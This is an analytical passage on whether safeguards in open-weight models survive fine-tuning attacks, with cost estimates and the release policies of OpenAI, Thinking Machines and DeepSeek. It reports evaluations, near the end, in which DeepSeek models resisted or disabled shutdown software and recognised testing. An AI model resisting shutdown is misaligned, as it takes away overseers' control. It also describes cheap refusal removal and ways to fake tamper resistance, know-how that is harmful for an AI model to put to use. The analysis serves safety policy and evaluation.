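The largest attack on the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* offers a check on this. It used about 300 million tokens on a model with 6.9 billion parameters. At six operations per parameter per token, that takes 6 × (6.9 × 10^9) × (3 × 10^8), or about 1.2 × 10^19, operations. A modern processor with a peak speed of 10^15 operations a second might average 40 percent of that in practice, so it would need about 8.6 hours. Volkov paid at most about $3.33 an hour for a processor in 2024. At that price, the attack would cost about $29.

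O'Brien and colleagues took longer, about 17 hours on two processors, which is 34 processor-hours, or about $113 at the same hourly rate. "Minutes" therefore understates how long this attack takes on a single machine, but the price is about right.

Pretraining the same model took 550 billion tokens, about 1,800 times as many as the attack used. At the same prices, it would cost roughly $50,000 to $200,000. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) describes the aim of tamper-resistant training as making the cost of removal closer to that of full retraining than to that of a few steps of fine-tuning. The largest published attack on the filtered models cost less than a thousandth as much as retraining. Running it on a model ten times larger, with the same text, would cost about ten times as much, which is still only $300 to $1,100.

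These figures cover a single run. A fuller estimate would be

cost of removal = number of attempts × computing per attempt + training material + skilled work

Suppose an attacker needs 40 attempts at $113 each and two months of help from a biologist who charges $10,000 a month. (The number of attempts and the biologist's fee are invented.) The computing would cost about $4,500 and the biologist $20,000. In this example, most of the protection comes from the need for expertise, which an estimate based on computing alone would leave out. Casper and colleagues say it is unclear how much of a barrier the training material is.

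The largest attack that O'Brien and colleagues tried cost $113 and stopped at 10,000 steps, but that is not the price at which the safeguard breaks. Defeating the filter completely by the same method might take ten times as much training, or someone might find a cheaper method.

A paper from October 2026 suggests that there may be one. Domenic Rosati, who had earlier developed RepNoise, worked on it with a new team. In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the filtered and unfiltered *Deep Ignorance* models for 293 steps on WMDP's biology questions. They also repeated the attack after a preparation step that takes little compute and leaves a model's answers unchanged.

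| Model | Questions used in training | Questions held back |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Filtered | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered, after preparation | 69.3% | 54.0% |
| Unfiltered, prepared to learn slowly | 61.5% | 42.7% |

On the questions used in training, the prepared filtered model caught up completely. On the held-back questions, the gap shrank from about 15 points to 6. The held-back questions are the better measure of recovered knowledge, because a model can memorise the answers to questions it has trained on. Rosati and colleagues conclude that filtering may add little or no tamper resistance, but their results support a weaker conclusion. Each figure comes from only three runs, and part of the rise in scores could reflect skill at taking tests.

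The last row should worry a regulator more, because the researchers made an unfiltered model, with all its biology knowledge intact, look at least as resistant as the filtered one. A developer could do the same by accident or on purpose, and an attacker who knew could undo it with little effort.

Rosati and colleagues draw a general lesson about certificates. If a developer guarantees that removal will cost at least B, then

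B ≤ cost of the cheapest attack in the family the guarantee covers

A guarantee has no definite meaning unless it names the family of attacks it covers. Proving that the target information is absent doesn't help either. In one artificial example, a model retained none of that information by either of the two measures used, but still learned the forbidden task in a single step.

### What a pledge could require

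A pledge that a safeguard will resist tampering should therefore start by naming the people it has to resist and what they can spend. At the low end, Noam Schwartz of the security company Alice told NPR, in WXXI News' version of the story, that anyone with a laptop costing about $400 can now remove a model's refusals. At the high end, the EU code's thieves have €1 million. The evidence so far suggests something like this:

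| Who changes the model | Resources | Ordinary refusals | Filtered biology data |
|---|---|---|---|
| A clinic | Its own harmless documents | May weaken | Holds |
| An amateur | A $400 laptop and free software | Fail | Probably holds |
| A skilled individual | $5,000 of computing and a collection of papers | Fail | Unclear |
| A professional group | €1 million and several months | Fail | Probably fails |

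The entry for the amateur would change if someone shared an add-on file that restored the missing biology knowledge. A company could honestly promise today that its model will withstand the clinic, and perhaps the amateur too if its filtering is good, as long as it says the promise covers nothing more.

People who didn't build the safeguard should test it. They need the weights, enough time, many attempts and a free choice of methods, including those that involve no training. The company should report their best attack rather than the average. Paying testers for breaking the safeguard would help, since those who want to be hired again may prefer to find few weaknesses. Even then, a failed attempt shows only that those testers couldn't break the safeguard with that budget.

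The company should also compare the cost of removal with the cheapest alternative source, because an attacker will use whichever is cheaper:

attacker's cost = min(cost of tampering with this model, cost of an equally capable alternative)

Suppose a company spends heavily on a safeguard that costs $50,000 to remove, but an equally capable model without refusals is already free on Hugging Face. Attackers will download the free model, and the safeguard will prevent nothing. If the company's model is the most capable open-weight model, attackers have no free equivalent, and the $50,000 cost may stop many of them.

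This comparison is fair to a company whose model adds little, but it gives every company an excuse to wait for the others. Counting only alternatives that exist on the day of release and are equally good at the dangerous task in question would partly fix this. The company with the best open model then could not cite another model as an alternative. A safeguard would also matter most on that model, since it becomes the alternative every other company can cite.

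A pledge should also require the defended model to remain useful. Otherwise a company could pass by publishing a model like TAR, which resists attack a little better but scores less than half as well on MMLU-Pro. Market pressure might prevent this, since few customers would want such a model, but a company could submit a damaged version for testing and release a more capable one with a weaker safeguard. Testers should examine the weights the company publishes, compare them with the undefended model, and check how much ability remains after an attack.

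The hardest requirement to set is a margin for methods that nobody has invented yet, which a developer needs because it can't update published weights. If removal becomes f times cheaper each year, then a safeguard meant to withstand a given budget for n years needs

cost of removal at release ≥ budget × fⁿ

A safeguard meant to keep out someone with a $10,000 budget for three years would have to cost $80,000 to remove at release if that cost halves every year, or $10 million if it falls tenfold every year. Nobody knows how fast the cost will fall. Volkov's estimates for removing refusals imply a fall of much more than tenfold a year between 2022 and 2024, though refusals were easy to remove and the cost of defeating a better safeguard might fall more slowly. A company could reasonably promise resistance for a limited period, perhaps until it expects equally capable models to be common, and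 admit that it can't promise more.

No published defence meets all of these conditions against a skilled attacker. A regulator that required every capable open-weight model to meet them would in effect ban such models, unless companies could also comply, as the EU code allows, by showing that the model isn't dangerous without its safeguards. The conditions are more useful for testing companies' claims. A company that says its safeguards survive tampering should have to meet the conditions, and one that makes no such claim should assess its model as if the safeguards were absent.

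### What companies have shipped

In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, assessed whether developers protect their safeguards from fine-tuning. It recorded "No tamper-resistant safeguards" for OpenAI's gpt-oss, Google's Gemma, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, xAI's Grok 1, DeepSeek's R1, Zhipu's GLM-4.6 and Alibaba's Qwen3. These judgements rest largely on the models' public pages, so the institute could have missed an undisclosed safeguard, though a company with a working one would have good reason to advertise it. OpenAI had filtered gpt-oss's training data, but the study by Wallace and others found the filtering ineffective.

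Little seems to have changed since then. In July 2026 Thinking Machines described safety testing and staged releases but still treated removing dangerous capabilities as a subject for research. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* describes some newer ideas as promising, including mathematically verifiable limits on what a model can do, but says nobody has demonstrated them at the scale of the leading models.

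The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) still assesses protection from fine-tuning, as one of nine indicators behind its grade for current harms. OpenAI and Google DeepMind got a C for current harms, Zhipu and Alibaba a C-minus, Meta and DeepSeek a D-minus, and Mistral an F. These grades are weak evidence about tamper resistance because the other eight indicators cover other matters, including privacy and military use.

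Mistral objected that the institute's approach penalises open models. It told Axios, in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), that its customers decide how to fine-tune and deploy its models and can add the safety controls they need. This is a good answer for a bank or a clinic, which wants its model to behave safely and knows its own circumstances better than Mistral does. But it doesn't address people who download the same weights to misuse them, and Mistral has signed a code that explicitly covers fine-tuning attacks.

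No defence works well yet, so it is hard to blame a company for not shipping one if it is bound only to make a proper effort. It has less excuse for not testing what happens when its safeguards fail. Yet in March 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported such tests before release. In *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs*, OpenAI's researchers fine-tuned gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking.

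## gpt-oss, Inkling and DeepSeek: deciding on release as if the safeguards were gone

OpenAI ran those tests because it expected people to strip gpt-oss of its refusals. Its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) warns that after release, determined attackers could retrain the models to cause harm, and that OpenAI could then neither add protections nor revoke access. A developer in that position can still remove the safeguards itself before release, measure what the resulting model can do, and publish the weights only if the result is acceptable.

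Meta committed to an early version of this rule in its Frontier AI Framework of February 2025. If it judged a model's risk to be high, it would keep the model in-house until mitigations reduced the risk, and if it judged the risk critical, it would stop development. Meta has since replaced the framework with its Advanced AI Scaling Framework. The rule doesn't require refusals that survive fine-tuning, which nobody knows how to build, and a Seoul signatory that withholds a dangerous model keeps its promise.

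### Two meanings of "acceptable"

Let θ* stand for the most dangerous version of a model that an attacker with a given budget could make from the published weights, and D for how dangerous a model is. A developer can then apply two tests:

absolute test: D(θ*) ≤ T

marginal test: D(θ*) − D(best open model) ≤ m

T is the most danger the developer will accept from a model, and m is the most danger it will add beyond that of models people can already download. The left side of the marginal test is the release's marginal risk. A model can pass one test and fail the other. The first open-weight model with real skill in virology might stay under T and still add a good deal of risk. A model well over T adds no risk if an equally dangerous one is already on Hugging Face.

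OpenAI applied both tests to gpt-oss. For the absolute test, it used the "High" level in its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for severe risks. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives novices meaningful help, beyond what they could get elsewhere, in creating known biological threats.

### What gpt-oss could do at its worst

OpenAI imagined an attacker with technical expertise and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. This assumption is generous to the attacker, who could spend a large fraction of the original training cost. Training the larger gpt-oss model took 2.1 million processor-hours, or about $7 million at the price Volkov paid in 2024. The budget is also similar to the €1 million that the EU code assumes for thieves of unreleased weights.

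The researchers first removed the model's refusals, which brought the refusal rate close to zero without harming general ability. They then trained the model to be as capable as possible in biology and, separately, in hacking. They left out the framework's third category, AI that improves itself, because they thought the model was nowhere near High.

One of the biology tests asks about the stages of creating a biological threat, from the first idea to release. The finished gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer, so a developer that tested only that version would not have learned how well it could do. After the extra training, it scored above the level of human experts, which OpenAI put at roughly 20 percent.

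| Test | Retrained gpt-oss against o3 | Against other open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Unwritten laboratory know-how | One point higher | About level with Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in laboratory protocols | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek R1 |
| Questions on creating a threat | Lower | No clear difference |
| Troubleshooting experiments | Lower | Clearly higher |
| Four outside biology tests, on average | About level | 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1 |
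| Hacking | No better on any test | Not compared |

The o3 in the table is a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below High. For the biology tests, OpenAI used a version of o3 without refusals to approximate what a skilled attacker might get from the hosted model.

The outside tests, which OpenAI ran with the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, are less reassuring than the internal ones. A model about level with o3 is below the High threshold only if o3 was, and o3 was near it. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, noted that o3 had beaten the expert baseline on three of four biology tests, all but the one on finding errors in protocols. In July 2025, a few weeks before the release of gpt-oss, OpenAI had begun treating ChatGPT Agent as High in biology. gpt-oss therefore had little margin on the absolute test in biology, and the result depended heavily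 on how well a few tests measured practical laboratory skill.

The margin was wider in hacking, where OpenAI judged even o3 to be well below its High threshold. Neither o3 nor gpt-oss could break into any of five simulated computer networks without hints. The extra training barely helped gpt-oss, partly because it had never refused the hacking tasks. Repeated attempts could help an attacker more. OpenAI estimated that with 367 attempts at each, the model would solve three quarters of the professional-level challenges. An attacker could fail that often without being noticed when searching published code for flaws, but probably not when attacking a live network.

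To estimate the marginal risk, OpenAI compared its retrained gpt-oss with rival models it had not retrained. This probably exaggerated the added risk, since the same retraining would have improved the rivals too. Even so, another open-weight model came close on most biology tests. The researchers concluded that gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological capability already available, without significantly advancing the frontier. They judged the marginal risk to be small but called their results noisy.

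OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and found that the retrained model had not reached High in either field. OpenAI published the weights on 5 August 2025 and says the results contributed to that decision.

The study also helps explain the disappointing results of data filtering in gpt-oss. OpenAI cut several biology datasets by about half, whereas O'Brien and colleagues removed every document their word search flagged. gpt-oss did about as well on biology as o4-mini, an OpenAI model trained without that cut. This is good evidence that halving the material achieves little, but weak evidence that removing all of it would also fail.

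### What METR was allowed to review

METR reviewed the method before OpenAI finished the study. It made 17 recommendations, and OpenAI says it adopted nine. METR classed six as urgent and judged that OpenAI had carried out five of them. These included making the test on protocol errors more reliable and separating questions the model refused to answer from questions it couldn't answer. Otherwise, a low score could have meant either that the model was safe or that the researchers had failed to remove its refusals.

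The sixth urgent recommendation was to publish clear criteria for High. OpenAI replied that it decides through "a holistic process". It later said that it had preregistered internal thresholds for biology, but it didn't share them with METR. METR could therefore judge whether OpenAI had tried hard enough to make the model dangerous, but not how far the result was from the threshold for High.

The review had other restrictions. OpenAI would consider only changes it could make within 14 working days, and it didn't ask METR whether publishing the weights was a good idea. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish its account. METR says the approval process didn't change its conclusions, though OpenAI had it remove a reference to an earlier draft of the study.

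METR also describes a case that OpenAI's imagined attacker doesn't cover. A biology start-up with more money than that attacker might retrain gpt-oss extensively for legitimate purposes and publish the new weights, which other people could then build on. The most dangerous version of the model might then come from several developers who meant no harm.

OpenAI lists similar limits. Its training material was small and had gaps, the software that let the model use tools was simple, and most of its tests were harmless substitutes for the dangerous task. Each of these limits could have made OpenAI underestimate the worst case. OpenAI later presented the study, with the same method and findings, at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference.

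### Inkling and the limits of comparison

Thinking Machines released Inkling and a smaller version, Inkling-Small, in July 2026. Because neither was among the most capable models, Thinking Machines mainly asked whether the weights would add material risk beyond existing open-weight models (the marginal test). It concluded that they probably wouldn't.

The company tested the models in three ways. Its own staff tested knowledge of weapons and hacking, and whether the models could put that knowledge to use in realistic settings. They also tried ordinary harmful requests, including ones that combined text with images or sound, in 17 languages. The results were in line with those of other open-weight models. The second part was outside testing, for which four organisations had access to Inkling before release:

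- Scale AI looked for general misuse.
- Handshake AI tested how the model treated vulnerable users, for example in conversations about suicide or eating disorders.
- FAR.AI, one of the groups behind TamperBench, tried to draw out dangerous abilities in weapons and hacking.
- Apollo Research tested whether the model would deceive or sabotage its users, and whether it could tell that it was being tested.

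Finally, the company ran a fine-tuning study to bring out the models' worst-case capabilities, as OpenAI had done for gpt-oss. This was particularly important because the models were built for customers to modify.

Of the four outside groups, only FAR.AI covered the severe risks for which removable refusals matter most. Apollo's findings help an honest customer predict how the model will behave, but someone with the weights can train it to behave differently.

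Thinking Machines writes that not advancing the frontier of dangerous capability is "important but not sufficient". It also considered whether Inkling's handling of images and sound, its ease of customisation or its accessibility would make a harmful ability easier to use. These features can matter even if the model scores no higher than its rivals. For example, a model that can interpret a photograph of a failed experiment is more useful to a beginner than one that needs an accurate description in words. OpenAI similarly said of gpt-oss that ease of fine-tuning and a tendency to invent facts could affect marginal risk without showing up in a comparison of scores.

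The company also proposes options besides publishing or withholding the weights. A developer can begin with monitored access, let customers fine-tune a hosted copy, give vetted defenders the model early, and publish the weights later if the evidence supports it. A withheld model may become safe enough to publish once defenders have fixed the weaknesses it could exploit. This is more plausible for software than for biology, if Amodei is right that biological defences arrive slowly.

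### DeepSeek's three levels

Until recently, DeepSeek had published nearly all its large models, according to Clubic's *Craintes sur l'IA*. The South China Morning Post's *DeepSeek evaluates AI models for ‘frontier risks’* (2025) reported that the company had privately tested models for severe risks, when Chinese developers didn't publish such findings. On 3 December 2026, DeepSeek put a summary of its risk policy on its website.

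DeepSeek's AI risk management policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. DeepSeek will assess publishing a model's weights separately from offering access through its website or API. Before publishing any model's weights, it must test the model in all four areas without its service-side safeguards, according to *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (刘, 2026).

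In each area, DeepSeek compares the new model with existing ones and assigns a level. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026) sets out most of the conditions:

| Level | Ability in the risk area | Condition for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Pass the applicable safety assessment |
| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the frontier | Analyse the risk against "red lines", apply mitigations and get the ethics committee's approval |
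| L3 | At or above the frontier | Show a sufficient margin between the remaining risk and the red lines, record it in writing and get the committee's approval |

The Chinese technology site IT之家 adds that at L2 the company must consider releasing the model in stages. At L3 the default is not to publish. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, DeepSeek can pause the release, switch to another version of the model or remove the dangerous ability, according to 凤凰网's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026). Removing an ability from a finished model would be difficult, since unlearning has so far mostly hidden knowledge rather than erased it.

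These news reports describe a test without the filters and monitors that DeepSeek runs on its own servers, and none of them mentions hostile fine-tuning. A model can keep its refusal training during such a test, but anyone who downloads it can then remove the refusals. In OpenAI's testing, gpt-oss scored zero on the questions about creating a biological threat even with no outside filter, which shows how large the difference between removing filters and removing refusals can be.

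DeepSeek's tests may still catch some of this. 凤凰网 lists three kinds, which test what a model can do, what it tends to do, and whether mitigations work. An ability test that uses harmless virology questions would give a realistic score even if the model refuses dangerous ones. The mitigation tests could also include an attempt to train the mitigations away. As reported, though, the policy requires removing only the service-side safeguards, which is less than OpenAI and Thinking Machines did.

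Tests of what a model tends to do need particular care before an open release. DeepSeek distinguishes a model that can deceive people from one that is also inclined to, and says risk depends on both. This is sensible for accidents, since most users will run the model unchanged. For deliberate misuse, a weak inclination to cause harm gives little protection, because cheap fine-tuning is especially effective at changing a model's inclinations. DeepSeek would need to base its safety margin for biological weapons or cyberattacks on what the model can do.

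### Concordia AI's warning about V4 Pro

Days before the policy appeared, the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI published an evaluation, funded by DeepSeek, of the company's most advanced model, V4 Pro. Hoje Macau's *Modelo da DeepSeek ultrapassou tentativas de desactivação* (2026) reports that the version released in August was substantially safer than the April version. Concordia covered five kinds of risk, including cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats. It found that the model had a "limited capacity" to copy itself or deceive its developers, though it resisted being shut down in some tests.

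Concordia warned that malicious users with enough technical skill could get round the mechanisms behind the improvement. A developer releasing open weights shouldn't count that kind of improvement towards its safety margin. If the August model is safer mostly because it behaves better, then with the safeguards removed from both models it may be about as dangerous as the April model, or more dangerous if its abilities have grown. To find out, someone would have to fine-tune both versions for harm, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, and compare the results.

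The evaluation came out about three months after DeepSeek released the August version, so the public couldn't use it to judge that release beforehand, though it can inform the next one.

### When small additions accumulate

L1 is DeepSeek's version of the marginal test. A model that is weaker in a risk area than the best open-weight model needs no committee approval, however dangerous the best model is. Each stronger release then becomes the baseline for the next one.

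Suppose the strongest open-weight model scores 60 on a measure of biological danger and the best closed model scores 80. DeepSeek builds a model that scores 62, which puts it at L2, so the committee examines it and DeepSeek publishes it. A competitor then publishes one that scores 66. When DeepSeek's next model scores 65, it falls into L1 and doesn't need the committee's approval, although it is more dangerous than the earlier model, which did. If the best closed model meanwhile reaches 90, a model that scores 82 moves from L3 to L2. The written definitions of the levels stay the same, but each level comes to include more dangerous models.

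OpenAI foresaw this problem. Its study warns that a series of open releases could push capabilities up to High or beyond without any one of them making a clear jump. If the best open model starts at D₀ and each new release adds d, then after n releases

danger of the best open model = D₀ + n × d

On the external biology tests, retrained gpt-oss beat DeepSeek R1 by 3 to 5 points. If each new release scored 4 points higher than the last, from a hypothetical starting score of 50, the fifth would reach a hypothetical limit of 70 and the sixth would pass it. All six developers could truthfully say that their model was only slightly better than the one before.

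Defenders of the marginal test reasonably reply that if a release adds no harm, withholding it deprives hospitals and researchers of a useful model without protecting anyone, because an attacker will download an equivalent. One careful company also can't hold the baseline down by itself, since others will release comparable models. *Red Lines* (2026), an American report on the national security risks of Chinese AI, counts at least seven Chinese developers that release highly capable systems with open weights.

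The reply works if a release adds nothing, but a developer can rarely establish that. OpenAI said the uncertainty on some of its tests was several percentage points, as large as the 4-point step in the example. A finding of "no significant difference" can therefore miss steps of that size, which add up. The choice of comparison also matters, because if a rival releases a dangerous model without testing it, that model becomes the baseline for everyone else.

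A developer could compare each new model with a fixed reference, such as the best open-weight model of January 2025, as well as with today's best, and report both differences. The fixed comparison would show how far the whole series had moved. Developers would still need an absolute limit to decide when to stop, and DeepSeek's red lines could serve as one if they don't change. The reports on its policy don't say where the lines are or whether the company will apply them to an L1 model.

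Once someone has published a model above the limit, the absolute test still rules out releasing another like it, while the marginal test allows it. Withholding a truly equivalent model would prevent little harm, so the marginal test seems the better guide to that decision. It is a poor guide to earlier releases, before any published model had exceeded the limit.

### How long can open models stay under the limit?

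A closed model that crosses an absolute limit can stay on the market behind service-side safeguards, but an open-weight model of the same ability can't. How long companies can keep publishing the weights of their strongest models under this approach therefore depends on how far those models trail the closed frontier. Mozilla estimated the gap at about four months, and the *Singapore Consensus* put it at 3 to 12 months.

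OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent as High in biology from July 2025. If the lag of 3 to 12 months applies to biology, open-weight models would have reached the same ability roughly between October 2025 and July 2026. Some of the open-weight models that Thinking Machines compared with Inkling might therefore already have been at a level OpenAI would not have published. This is an inference from general lags, and no one has shown it by retraining the models. In hacking, Anthropic reported on Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, so with the same lag an open-weight equivalent would appear between July 2026 and April 2027.

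The lag differs by skill, however. Moonshot released Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, on 16 July 2026. Within a day it had overtaken Anthropic's Fable 5 on a leaderboard for frontend coding, which means programming the parts of a website that users see, according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026). Doing well at frontend coding is weak evidence that a model can help someone grow viruses. Stanford HAI's policy brief *Beyond DeepSeek* (2025) had already judged that Chinese models seemed to have caught up with or even passed their global counterparts in advanced capabilities.

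Tests of DeepSeek V4 by the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) give a reason for caution about such claims. V4 looked competitive with leading American models on the benchmarks in DeepSeek's technical report, but it did worse on some benchmarks the report had not featured, including one for hacking. CAISI had chosen its tests in advance, so it couldn't have picked them for their results.

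The choice of tests could also affect DeepSeek's levels. A lower score in a risk area means fewer obstacles to releasing a model, so the incentive is the opposite of that in advertising, where a company wants its model to look strong. If DeepSeek may choose both the tests and the reference models, it could place the same model at L2 with one set and L3 with another. Committing to both before seeing any results, as CAISI did, would largely prevent this.

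OpenAI doesn't expect this approach to work indefinitely. In its study, it says even small open-weight models may reach High if progress continues at a similar pace. It suggests that safe releases will then require new methods, such as training that prevents people from tuning a model towards certain tasks, and a society better prepared for biological and cyber threats. It cites TAR among other methods. A developer can postpone its need for a lasting safeguard by testing the model with its safeguards removed, but it will need one to keep publishing models near the frontier.

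### Who checks the margin

A margin is the distance between the measured danger of the worst version and the limit:

margin = T − D(θ*)

An outsider needs both D and T to check it. METR helped improve the measurement of D for gpt-oss but never saw T. Inkling's outside testers could report how it did in their own areas, but the company drew the overall conclusion. DeepSeek's ethics committee approves releases at L2 and L3. It has at least seven members, drawn from the management, security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and may invite outside experts if necessary. This means that people who build and sell the model help decide whether it is safe to publish.

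An internal committee can still be useful, because lawyers and security staff may resist a product team's deadline. Yicai Global also reports that written records at L3 must be traceable, so members will know that someone could later ask why they approved a release. But DeepSeek has announced only internal records. 刘 doubts that companies will strictly enforce rules they set for themselves, especially when safety conflicts with commercial interests.

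One remedy is to pay outside testers. DeepSeek agreed not to change or block Concordia's findings, according to Metro Libre's *DeepSeek encarga a una consultora externa una evaluación*. This gave Concordia more freedom to publish than METR had with gpt-oss. A consultancy that hopes for more work may still soften its criticism, but the agreement removes the most obvious way to suppress a bad result. Tencent and Zhipu have also brought in outside evaluators.

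The Beijing group Fangcun AI evaluated DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in October 2026 without being asked, and without money or special access from DeepSeek. The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* reports that the model disabled software meant to shut it down in 39 percent of tests in which it received only a warning, and in 2 percent when the instructions explicitly told it to allow the shutdown. The model often seemed to recognise that it was being tested, so it may behave differently in ordinary use.

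Fangcun's chief executive, Li Xiaojian, told Global Times in *Chinese AI firm Fangcun urges greater attention to AI safety* that open-weight models give outsiders more opportunity for scrutiny than closed ones. This is a real advantage, because anyone with the skill and money can repeat OpenAI's experiment on a published model and show that a margin was too optimistic. But Fangcun tested DeepSeek's model as an agent through its public interface, so the results don't show what a hostile user could do with the weights. And if someone exposes a bad margin after publication, the developer can correct only its next release decision.

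A government could also check the margin. The EU's AI Office can demand documents and evaluate models, but developers don't need its approval before they publish weights. In China, the state may act as an informal check before release. In a New York Times story carried by 聯合新聞網's *陸開源AI拓展海外市場 北京憂「數據投毒」等風險*, a senior researcher at the Carnegie Endowment expects that Beijing would never give the public unrestricted access to models that really could carry out cyberattacks or make dangerous viruses easier to produce. This is a prediction about political priorities, and Beijing also worries about models that evade its censorship, a concern that has little to do with whether they are dangerous to anyone else.

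Publishing T in full could hint to attackers which abilities matter, but a company could share it confidentially with a regulator or an evaluator that the company can't overrule. METR made a similar suggestion for OpenAI, that it regularly update concrete thresholds and share them with the public or outside reviewers before any test that uses them. The reviewer would then know the limit before seeing the score, and the company couldn't change that limit afterwards to fit a model it had already decided to release.
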